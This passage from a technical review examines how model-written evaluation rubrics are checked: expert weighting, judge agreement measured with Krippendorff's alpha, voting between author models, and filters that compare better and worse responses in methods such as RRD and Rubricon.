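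### Ten experts' rubrics against a simulated panel

Aich and colleagues also applied the weight statistics to the undamaged rubrics. Twelve had no usable ranking because the panel gave all their criteria the same score. Across the other 48, the correlation between weight and essentialness averaged 0.195. It was negative in 10 of them, where the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less essential.

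All five "experts" on the panel were GPT-5.5 playing roles that a model had written, according to the paper's appendices, so the finding is that 10 expert rubrics differ from GPT-5.5's judgment of what matters most. The paper presents these rubrics as examples of miscalibrated weighting by experts, but the model may be the one that is wrong, and the study has no human panel to settle it. The five personas also don't provide five independent opinions, because a misunderstanding in the underlying model can affect all of them. The check with Claude and Gemini models covered only the fall in essentialness after planting faults, so it doesn't show whether other models would rank these 10 rubrics in the same way.

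Chance could also explain the 10 rubrics in which weight and essentialness were negatively correlated. The rubrics had about 14 criteria on average, judging by how many disappeared when half were deleted. With so few criteria, even if the true correlation were 0.195 for every expert, the measured correlation would still be negative in about 12 of the 48 rubrics through random variation. The 10 cases are therefore weak evidence that those experts weighted their rubrics worse than the others did.

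Aich and colleagues planted weight faults in 35 rubrics by moving weight from core criteria to others without changing any text. The average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the lowest dose and then hardly changed, while the core criteria's share of the weight kept falling with each dose, from 0.72 to 0.08. Of the 17 other signals, only the one whose formula uses weights changed, so a check of the wording can miss bad weights completely. But the same simulated panel had decided which criteria were core, so the experiment couldn't test whether the panel's ranking was right.

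A developer who finds a negative correlation has reason to ask the expert about the weights, but no good reason to change them automatically.

### Models revising their own rubrics

The model that wrote a rubric can also inspect and revise it. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated revision barely changed how often a judge using the rubric chose the response that people preferred. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7% as the number of revisions increased. With Gemini 3 Flash, it went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%. Both models had plenty of room to improve, since they reached 73.4% and 85.3% with human rubrics.

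In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) separated inspection of the text from other kinds of revision. They had GPT-5.1 write five rubrics per task, chose the best one and added useful criteria from the other four. The model then broke the task prompt into separate requirements, checked whether the rubric covered each one, and wrote criteria for any gaps. To measure quality, they scored responses from eight models with both the generated rubric and an expert one, and correlated the two rankings.

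Checking the rubric against the prompt left the average correlation at 0.362. Later steps, most of which used responses, raised it to 0.408. The prompt check added only 0.7 criteria per rubric on average, which suggests that the rubrics already covered nearly everything the prompts explicitly asked for. The missing criteria probably concerned things the prompts left unstated. In the savings example, a list of the user's explicit requests would include calculating the savings but not asking for the interest rate.

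Tkachenko and colleagues' results don't quite establish their stronger claim that existing models cannot properly judge their own rubrics. The prompt check came after two other rounds of improvement, so few problems may have remained by then. The final step combined a test on responses with a model's assessment of which criteria a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, and both may have contributed to the gain from 0.395 to 0.408.

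A model's bias toward its own work doesn't seem to be the whole problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite guidelines for judging news summaries, medical answers and conversations. Opus 5.5 hadn't written the originals, and it made one attempt to clarify them without seeing any responses or verdicts. The rewrite produced no detectable change in how well five judges agreed with human ratings on any of the three datasets. However, the instructions prohibited adding requirements, so Opus 5.5 couldn't have fixed an omission even if it had noticed one.

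In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) offer a more basic explanation for such results. They imagine a user who wants a Total column added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that no other sheet is modified. Although this rubric looks complete, it passes both a solution that uses formulas and one that pastes in fixed numbers, and only the formulas will update when the data change. A third solution changes the style of a heading on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't specify whether that counts as a modification.

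Hasanbeig and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that none of these defects is visible from the rubric alone. A reader who works with spreadsheets might think of the formulas, and a careful one could notice that "modified" is vague. But such a reader has to imagine the solutions that would expose the problem, and a model that failed to imagine them while writing the rubric may fail again while reviewing it.

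## Agreement between author models and between judges

Developers often use several author models because one may think of a requirement that another overlooks. They can have these models write rubrics for the same task and see which criteria more than one of them proposes. They can also have several judges apply one criterion to the same responses and see whether the verdicts match.

Papers tend to call both agreement between author models and agreement between judges "consensus", but they are evidence about different things. If three author models separately require a response to the savings question to ask for the interest rate, that is some reason to believe the requirement matters. If three judges agree that a response asks for the rate, that shows only that the criterion is clear enough to apply. All three author models might require an answer to be "sufficiently detailed" while the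 judges disagree about which answers are. Every judge could also correctly apply a criterion that doesn't matter, such as a single author model's requirement that a haiku include five academic citations.

### When two criteria are the same

A developer has to decide which criteria match before counting how many author models proposed each one. Comparing the text catches only exact copies, so it would miss that "asks the user for the interest rate" and "requests the missing rate" mean the same thing.

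The number of criteria that two models share can depend on whether differently named criteria are counted as the same. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write general criteria for four kinds of text. For chatbot conversations, the open model Llama 3.3 proposed coherence, relevance, engagement, contextual understanding and fluency. GPT-4o proposed the first three as well, and added creativity, depth, politeness and humour, so the two models shared three of nine criteria. For summaries of biomedical papers, each proposed seven criteria, and three of the names matched. They shared a fourth if Llama's "completeness" means the same as GPT-4o's "coverage".

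*PReMISE* describes a more careful method. It first converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and clusters similar embeddings. A model then splits each cluster into groups and writes a single criterion for each group. Two criteria belong in the same group only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, so criteria for factual accuracy about biology and about SQL, a database language, stay separate. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711.

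That is a good test, but a model has to apply it, and if it merges too many criteria, author models appear to agree when they don't. Suppose one author model writes a criterion requiring the response to calculate the savings accurately, and another writes one requiring it to refuse to calculate them without a rate. If the merging model combined both into "handles the calculation properly", two conflicting criteria would count as two votes for the same one.

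### Intersection, vote or union

Once the criteria are matched, a developer can keep those that every author model proposed (the intersection), those that a minimum number proposed (a vote), or all of them (the union). The argument for the intersection is that different models are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it is weaker if their mistakes are not independent.

Suppose three authors each include a particular bad criterion with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all three include it with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Now suppose half of that 0.2 comes from one shared cause, such as a false claim in all three models' training data. With probability 0.1, the cause makes all three include the criterion. Otherwise each includes it independently with probability 0.11, which keeps each author's total at 0.2. The chance that the criterion survives a unanimous vote is then

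0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10

This is more than twelve times the figure for independent errors. Adding authors barely lowers the chance if half of the errors are shared. With five authors, it stays at about 0.10, compared with 0.0003 if errors are independent.

Strict rules also discard good criteria. The last column of the table below covers a correct but easily overlooked criterion that each author model finds independently with probability 0.4.

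| Keep a criterion if it comes from | Bad criterion survives, independent errors | Bad criterion survives, half of errors shared | Good criterion survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three authors | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| At least two | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| At least one | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

With shared errors, the unanimous vote in this example keeps the bad criterion more often than the good one. Something similar could easily happen with the savings question. Most author models might treat it as having a numerical answer and write a criterion about accurate calculation, while only one writes a criterion about asking for the missing rate. A vote would keep the first criterion and delete the second.

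The probabilities here are invented, and the shared part could be much smaller. The medical review by Zhu and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Requiring three models to support each criterion reduced the share that experts found irrelevant from 13–14% to 0.7%. If half of the irrelevant criteria had come from a cause common to all three models, the share would have fallen only to about 7%. Most irrelevant criteria therefore seem to come from mistakes that the models don't have in common. The review is much less informative about false criteria, because the experts found almost none in either list.

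A developer could measure the overlap directly by having experts mark the bad criteria in one author model's rubrics, then checking how often a second author model wrote the same bad criterion for the same task. In the example above, the second model would repeat 20% of the bad criteria if errors were independent and 56% if half were shared.

### Five roles and several companies

A cheaper way to get varied criteria is to ask one model to play several roles. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write separate rubrics as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. They pooled the five lists and removed only exact duplicates, so a criterion could be kept even if only one role proposed it.

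In one of their examples, which resembles the savings question, a user asks for the investment strategy and operating history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The rubric from a single generic prompt rewards a response for listing and describing every company, while the pooled rubric rewards it for acknowledging that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope.

The roles also improved accuracy on JudgeBench. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, a judge using a single generic rubric chose the correct response 40.9% of the time. Pooling five generic rubrics from the same model raised this to 45.1%, and pooling the rubrics from the five roles raised it to 55.1%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 67.8% with one generic rubric to 74.8% with the roles. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, because a longer and more varied rubric is less likely to give two responses the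 same score.

Like the simulated expert panel in the previous section, the five roles are not independent. They also all read the same sample response, written by the model that plays them. If the sample answered the savings question using an assumed rate of 3%, it could lead every role to write criteria about the calculation. This would be a serious problem for a vote, but it doesn't defeat the purpose of a union, which needs authors that notice different things.

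Fu and colleagues do rely on agreement between roles in one way. They leave similar criteria in the pool, partly because they think a requirement that several roles mention is probably important, and the repeats give that requirement extra weight. When they had a model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points across five models and two benchmarks. So redundancy, which counts as a fault in the RIFT taxonomy, may have helped here. But accuracy could also have fallen because the merging deleted useful criteria or created more ties, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

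Using models from different companies removes at least one common source of error. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 110,000 rubrics by pooling criteria from models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A single model then merged repeated criteria and settled conflicts. To measure the effect, they trained the open model Qwen3-14B on rubrics from different versions of their system. Adding more author models raised its score on two medical benchmarks, from 63.8 to 65.0 on HealthBench and from 74.1 to 75.6 on LLMEval-Med.

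These gains are small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could explain them. They also don't support the paper's claim that pooling eliminates the bias of a single source. One model still decides which criteria to merge and how to resolve conflicts, and pooling doesn't remove a misconception that every author model shares. The experiment compared one author model with several, not merged criteria with unmerged ones, so it doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues' finding that merging did harm.

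### Measuring agreement between judges

For panels of judges, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much the judges disagree with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled their verdicts among the responses:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict. Unlike Cohen's kappa, which compares two judges, alpha works for any number of judges and can be calculated when some verdicts are missing. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

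Like kappa, alpha falls when nearly everything passes, even if judges disagree no more often. If pairs of judges disagree on 10% of responses, alpha is 0.8 when half of all verdicts are passes, but only 0.44 when 90% are. A low alpha can therefore mean that a criterion is unclear, or just that nearly every response passes it.

Running one judge several times is a much weaker test than using several judges, because a single judge can interpret a vague phrase in its own way every time. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports both tests. One judge applied the criteria to the same 30 responses five times and gave identical verdicts on 99.2% of items, with an average kappa of 0.98. In a separate test, three judges from different companies had pairwise kappas of 0.74 to 0.84. Experts wrote these criteria, and reviewers had already removed ones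 they found ambiguous, so the gap between the two results might be wider for model-written criteria that have not been reviewed.

Siro and colleagues likewise tested each model against itself and against others. In the first test, a model applied its own criteria twice, once with example scores in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores agreed in 69% of cases on average, ranging from 41% to 92% depending on the model and the dataset. The average for human-written criteria was 71%, so this measure does not support the paper's conclusion that models understand their own criteria better than human ones.

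In the second test, all five models applied the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written. The table below shows alpha for the criteria that the same author proposed for both conversations and biomedical summaries.

| Criterion | Author model | Conversations | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Llama 3.3 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Contextual understanding | Llama 3.3 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | Llama 3.3 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
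| Engagement | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Relevance | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Judges could agree well on a criterion for conversations and hardly at all on one with the same name for biomedical summaries. A developer who validates a criterion on one kind of task therefore can't assume that judges will apply it consistently on another.

The disagreement was a useful warning in this case, because judges who contradict one another can't all be right. When the models used human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 on conversations, but at no more than 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle biomedical text better.

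### Which criteria divide judges

Judges did not consistently agree more on factual criteria than on matters of taste. Among GPT-4o's criteria for conversations, alpha was 0.39 for creativity and 0.49 for humour, but 0.78 for depth, which sounds just as subjective. For the biomedical summaries, alpha was only 0.11 for accuracy and −0.11 for correct use of terminology, perhaps because the models didn't know enough medicine to check either.

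Han and Kim report similarly mixed agreement among newer judges on existing benchmarks. For news summaries, alpha was 0.76 for factual consistency with the article and 0.34 for fluency. For chatbot replies, it was 0.79 for using the supplied facts and 0.77 for sounding natural, but only 0.47 for being understandable. Perhaps nearly every reply was understandable, which would lower alpha even if the judges rarely disagreed.

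Li and colleagues found that a model trained only with positive criteria scored 66.2 on HealthBench, while one also trained with negative criteria, which describe something a response should avoid, scored 63.2. They attributed the lower score to judges being less accurate on negative criteria.

Han and Kim give an example of two judges from different companies agreeing on a wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They tested it on a made-up response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a correct explanation of why the response should fail, but marked the criterion as met. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without giving a reason. A developer who saw only the verdicts would have found that the two judges agreed.

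The choice of judges also affects measured agreement. Li and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's on 940 criteria. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and between 0.74 and 0.80 for models with 30 billion or more. A weak judge on a panel can therefore make a clear criterion look disputed.

Models from one company may also agree more than independent judges would. On the news summaries, Han and Kim found an average kappa of 0.71 among three Claude models and 0.58 among small models from three companies. The Claude group included larger models, so the effects of company and size are hard to separate. Still, three judges from one family probably provide less evidence than three independent judges.

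Judges may also agree because each scores the whole rubric at once. A judge with a good overall impression of a response may pass every criterion, and a second judge with the same impression would then agree on all of them, however badly written. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, reduces this effect by evaluating each criterion in a separate call to the model.

### Rewriting what judges disagree about

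If disagreement reveals unclear wording, a developer could improve a rubric without human labels by clarifying the disputed criteria. Han and Kim tested this idea along with the one-off rewrite described in the previous section. They used benchmark guidelines instead of generated rubrics, but the procedure would work the same way on either.

Their datasets were 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 medical items from HealthBench and 360 chatbot replies from USR. Each already had human ratings, which the procedure never used. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR guidelines into separate clauses, and HealthBench's 34 criteria were kept unchanged, giving 75 clauses in total. Five judges then applied every clause to a fifth of the data. The judges were Opus 5.5, two other Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

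Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts and selected the most disputed ones, up to five for each quality being rated and never more than half. For each selected clause, they gave Opus 5.5 the responses the judges had disagreed on, the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples that all five judges had passed or failed. Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected clause once, for a total of 23.

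Almost any added explanation or example might make judges agree more, so as a control, Opus 5.5 also rewrote, under the same instructions, 23 clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. The judges then scored the remaining four-fifths of the data with each version. Before starting, Han and Kim had committed to counting a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

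| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original | Difference in alpha from the random-clause control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

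On SummEval, the procedure increased agreement between the judges. This gain depended on choosing the disputed clauses to rewrite, since rewriting random ones barely changed alpha. But the judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, and the interval is consistent with a small improvement or a slightly larger decline.

The other two datasets showed no effect by the study's own standard. Agreement with physicians on HealthBench seems to have fallen, but the drop was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the table. The test there was also weak, because only five of the 34 criteria changed, they applied to 15% of the items, and none came with examples. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well on several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

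The random rewrites matched human ratings slightly better than the targeted ones did on all three datasets, though chance could explain each difference. These results don't support the idea that more agreement between judges brings their ratings closer to human ratings, but they also don't show that random editing works.

A likely reason is that Opus 5.5 had to pick one reading of an ambiguous clause without knowing which one the human raters had used. Suppose a criterion asks for "a realistic estimate" of the savings. Some judges take this to mean a calculation with a typical interest rate, and others a range across several rates. Rewriting the criterion as "calculates the savings at 3%" would end the disagreement but would also reward responses for using an invented interest rate.

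### Dropping what judges disagree about

A developer can also delete disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. The simplest rule is to keep a criterion only if all judges agree on every response, but this discards many good criteria. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that judges in an earlier financial benchmark erred about 4.5% of the time. Three such judges would all agree on one response with probability 0.955³ + 0.045³, or 0.87. They would agree on all of ten responses only 25% of the time, which is close to the share of criteria that the benchmark actually retained. With twenty responses, the share would fall to about 6%, even if nothing were wrong with the criteria.

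Chen and colleagues use a softer rule. They give each criterion the score

(1 + a) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of responses and a is the number on which all the judges agree. In their strictest setting, a criterion needs at least 0.80 to stay. Agreement on nine responses out of ten gives 0.83, which is enough, while eight out of ten gives 0.75. The added 1 and 2 prevent a criterion from passing on very little evidence. Agreement on two responses out of two scores only 0.75.

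On JudgmentBench, a set of 30 legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.60 to 0.74. This need not conflict with Han and Kim's result, because the two studies measured different things. The 0.74 covers only the criteria that passed the filter, which removed some on which the judges were less accurate, so the increase doesn't show that the judges became more accurate on any criterion. The human labels also record whether a response meets a criterion, which a person can judge correctly even if the criterion is bad.

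The filter did even better on financial reports, where kappa reached 0.97. But language models produced the reference labels there, so this mostly shows that the criteria some models agree on are also the ones other models agree on. The correlation between the filter's score for a criterion and agreement with the reference labels was 0.56 to 0.59 on financial reports, but only 0.13 on JudgmentBench, where the labels came from humans.

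Shared leniency may be part of the reason. The judges passed 56% to 63% of the JudgmentBench cases, while people passed 47%. If the people were right, even the strictest judge wrongly passed at least 8% of all cases. A filter based on agreement can't detect errors that all the judges share, and it will favour the criteria that produce them.

Deleting criteria also reduces coverage. In the financial tests, the filter removed more than half of the criteria, leaving 286 of 624 for one type of task and 81 of 195 for another. Some of the removed criteria may have been vague versions of important requirements, which an expert could have reworded instead.

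### Checking agreement against human preferences

*PReMISE* compares agreement with two measures closer to validity. One is how often a judge using the rubric picks the response people preferred. The other is how often an attacker model can write a response that scores high on a criterion while violating its purpose. The study applied these measures to rubrics from six methods across four sets of human preferences. Each rubric was meant for use with many prompts.

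The rubrics with the highest agreement weren't the best. Rubrics from a method called Auto-Rubric had the lowest alpha of the six methods, at 0.32, but they predicted human preferences best, at 68.7%, and were the hardest to exploit. The method with the highest alpha, 0.58, predicted preferences about as well, at 68.2%. On one dataset, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only about 3% of prompts, which may have lowered its alpha. Six methods are too few to establish a general relationship between agreement and rubric quality.

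What happened when the researchers repaired their own rubrics is more informative:

| Version of the rubrics | Alpha | Attacks that succeeded | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Criteria selected using human preferences | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| Wording changed to resist attacks, with a limit on lost agreement | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| Wording changed to resist attacks, with no such limit | 0.488 | 29.9% | 64.8% |

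Each of the three repairs improved the measure it was meant to improve but slightly lowered alpha, so a developer who accepted only changes that raised agreement would have rejected all three. The attack figures are approximate because a model labeled which attacks had succeeded, and human annotators confirmed only 73% of the successes they checked.

The first repair also shows that how often a model mentions a criterion doesn't indicate which responses people prefer. The original rubrics favoured criteria that came up often when a model compared pairs of responses. Length, for example, distinguished many pairs, but people chose the longer response only about half the time. The repair kept a criterion only if the responses people preferred usually scored higher on it, which required human judgments.

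Measuring disagreement between judges is still a cheap way to decide where experts should look first. Han and Kim's evaluation took about 130,000 judge requests and cost $237. They suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small number of human labels or the original instructions to choose the right reading. However, experts who reviewed only disputed criteria would probably never see the savings rubric's criterion that rewards an accurate calculation, because judges easily agree on the arithmetic.

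## Testing criteria on better and worse responses

Judges can agree perfectly on a criterion that rewards the wrong answer, as they would on the arithmetic in the savings example. A developer can catch some of these criteria by applying them to responses whose relative quality is already known. The test has four steps:

1. The developer collects several responses to the task, with some evidence of which ones are better.
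2. The judge applies each criterion to each response, without knowing which ones are better.
3. The developer compares how often the better and worse responses pass.
4. The developer drops any criterion that the worse responses pass more often.

Suppose people preferred a response that asked for the missing interest rate over one that assumed a rate of 3% and calculated the savings. Only the preferred response meets the criterion "asks the user for the interest rate", so the developer keeps it. Only the other response meets "calculates the savings accurately", so the developer drops that criterion.

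The first step, establishing which responses are better, is difficult. Developers rely on labelled preference pairs, responses from stronger and weaker models, or expert answers paired with deliberately poor ones. When this evidence is wrong, they can drop a good criterion and keep a bad one.

### Labelled preference pairs

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) uses preference pairs to build a large collection of rubrics for training other models. A model reads the prompt, both responses and the preference label, then writes criteria that explain why one response is better. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the rubric is kept only if the model picks the labelled winner. If a prompt has more than two responses, the model compares every pair and must be right on at least half of them.

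This test is easy to pass by chance. With a single pair, a rubric with no useful content would pass half the time. Four responses make six pairs, and a judge that guessed independently on each would get at least three right 66% of the time. Liu and colleagues then discard the pairs that the model got wrong but keep the rubric.

The filter also tests the rubric as a whole, so a bad criterion can get through if the good ones outweigh it. Suppose a savings rubric has three equally weighted criteria: pointing out that the rate is missing, asking for it, and calculating the savings accurately. The response that asks for the rate meets the first two, while the one that assumes 3% meets only the third. The rubric passes because the better response scores higher, even though the third criterion rewards the worse one.

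Another weakness is that the author model had the label before writing the criteria. If the preferred response happened to contain a table, a criterion requiring a table would help the rubric pass. Testing the rubric on responses that the author model hadn't been given would be a better check.

Not all the labels come from people. For the scientific and medical prompts, two reward models (models trained to predict which responses people prefer) ranked the responses, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the pair. If those models gave higher scores to confident figures, the filter would keep a savings rubric that rewards the assumed 3%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may still reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

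A rubric can also push a judge towards the right answer without changing its final choice. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measure this push with the margin

m = log P(better response) − log P(worse response)

where P is the probability that the judge assigns to each choice. They call a rubric helpful if the judge ends up on the right side with a larger margin than it had without a rubric. A misleading rubric leaves the judge on the wrong side, further from the right answer than before. Suppose the judge gives the better response a 60% chance with no rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still chooses correctly.

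Kawabata and Sugawara had small models write 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 response pairs. For one model, Tulu 3 8B, 4,903 of the pairs had at least one helpful rubric and at least one misleading one. The same model can therefore write rubrics that lead to opposite verdicts on the same pair, and a developer who generates only one rubric per task doesn't know whether it is helpful or misleading.

They then used these examples to train a judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful before applying it, and to ignore it if it isn't. The judge doesn't need labels for new tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, its average accuracy on four preference benchmarks was 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics.

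In a separate experiment on 300 difficult pairs, Qwen3-8B picked the preferred response 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated poorly. The gap probably overstates how well a developer could sort rubrics in practice, because GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well each rubric separated the preferred response from the rejected one in those same pairs.

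### A stronger model against a weaker one

Most tasks have no labelled pairs, so Shen and colleagues assume that a stronger model usually writes better responses. Their filter removes a criterion if it favours responses from the small Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o.

The filter is part of Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A model writes a first rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight pass a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and has the model split it into narrower ones. For example, "handles the missing information well" might become "points out that the rate is missing" and "asks the user for it". RRD then removes criteria that favour the weaker model or overlap with others, and repeats the process until it has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the benchmark of hard questions,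 the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Shen and colleagues justify this procedure with a limit on how often a rubric will choose the wrong response. They treat each criterion as a voter that says +1 for one response and −1 for the other. A criterion's edge, μ, is its average vote for the better response. If it is right 70% of the time and wrong 30%, μ is 0.4. In the simplest case, with m equally weighted criteria that all have the same edge,

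P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

where σ² measures the noise in each vote and ρ is the correlation between the criteria's errors. With σ² = 1, twenty independent criteria with an edge of 0.4 give a limit of 20%. The true error rate would be much lower, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what helps than as an estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the limit rises to 72%, and even an unlimited number of criteria would only bring it down to 67%. Adding criteria helps much less when they make the same mistakes.

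The derivation assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. This is easy to miss because the formula contains μ², which is the same for edges of −0.4 and 0.4. If the criteria tend to favour the worse response, adding more of them makes the rubric more reliably wrong. A savings rubric with ten criteria about accurate calculation would favour the response with the invented figure more consistently than a rubric with only one. The filter is supposed to enforce the assumption, but it measures a criterion's edge between two models, which may differ from its edge between better and worse responses.

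RRD also gives less weight to correlated criteria, using unlabelled responses to estimate how often criteria pass and fail together. This reduces double counting but does not remove it. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with a third, and all three vary equally. Each of the correlated criteria gets about 0.75 times the third criterion's weight, so together they still count about 1.5 times as much as the third.

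The table shows how often judges chose the correct or preferred response on JudgeBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of 10,200 pairs labelled by users of a public chatbot site.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
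| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

RRD did best in all four columns. The gain from adjusting the weights is most convincing on PPE, because the gain of 3.3 percentage points on JudgeBench is only about 12 of the 350 pairs.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement on JudgeBench depended on the sample responses from Gemini. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy with adjusted weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so Gemini's responses may have contained correct answers that GPT-4o then wrote into its criteria. Shen and colleagues didn't test RRD without the strong-against-weak filter, so their results don't show how much that filter contributed.

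### Measuring the edge

Tkachenko and colleagues turned this filter into a number that they could also use to compare whole rubrics. Their strong-weak edge for a criterion c is

edge(c) = pass rate on the stronger model's responses − pass rate on the weaker model's responses

For each task, the Rubricon system uses five responses from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 mini judges every response three times on each criterion, and Rubricon averages the verdicts. It then removes any criterion whose edge, meaning how much better the GPT-5.1 responses do on it than the Llama responses, is below −0.10.

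The table below applies this rule to invented results for the savings question. In the first case, most of the stronger model's responses point out that the interest rate is missing. In the second, most of them assume a rate and calculate correctly, while the weaker model's responses include one request for the rate, one correct calculation and one arithmetic error.

| Criterion | Stronger model notices the gap: passes | Edge | Stronger model assumes a rate: passes | Edge |
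|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user for the interest rate | 4 of 5 against 1 of 3 | +0.47 | 1 of 5 against 1 of 3 | −0.13 |
| Calculates the savings accurately | 1 of 5 against 2 of 3 | −0.47 | 4 of 5 against 1 of 3 | +0.47 |
| Does not promise a guaranteed return | 5 of 5 against 3 of 3 | 0 | 5 of 5 against 3 of 3 | 0 |

The first case works as intended. In the second, Rubricon would delete the most important criterion, asking for the rate, and keep the one that rewards an invented number. It would do so because the weaker model asked for the rate in a single response. If that model had never asked, the criterion's edge would have been +0.20 and Rubricon would have kept it.

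Rubricon starts with five draft rubrics and selects the one with the highest average edge. It then takes useful criteria from the other drafts, ignoring any that all the sample responses pass or that only the weaker model's responses pass. After checking the rubric against the prompt, it runs two probes. In negative probing, a model writes deliberately weak responses whose flaws the rubric might not cover, and a reviewer who sees only the task and the response lists the defects. In completeness probing, a model tries to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer looks for what is still missing. Both sets of findings become new criteria.

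The last step, pruning, removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and criteria that a model labels "shallow", meaning a weak or evasive response could satisfy them. The table below shows how closely rankings from the generated rubrics matched rankings from expert rubrics after each step, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Step | Criteria per rubric | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 20.6 | 0.359 |
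| Selecting the draft with the highest average edge | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Adding criteria from other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Checking against the prompt | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Probing with deliberately weak responses | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Probing for what is still missing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Selection by edge raised the average correlation by only 0.005, while the two probes raised it by 0.033. Pruning raised it by 0.013, but nearly all of that gain came from one of the four benchmarks, Prof Bench, which contributed only 28 professional tasks to this comparison.

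The second round is better evidence for pruning. Repeating the additions lowered the correlation from 0.408 to 0.400, and pruning then raised it to 0.428, with gains on all four benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from removing shallow criteria rather than from the edge. RRD reached 0.393 on the same comparison.

Tkachenko and colleagues also tried pooling all five drafts without removing any criteria. This gave a correlation of 0.402, close to the 0.408 from a full round of Rubricon, but with 103 criteria per rubric instead of 27. The main benefit of the first round was therefore a much shorter rubric, which takes less work to apply and is easier for an expert to review.

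Agreement with people's preferences improved less clearly. On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics scored the preferred response higher 59.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for RRD, with standard errors of nearly two percentage points. These figures exclude pairs with similar scores, which made up about half of Rubricon's comparisons.

### How often chance removes a criterion

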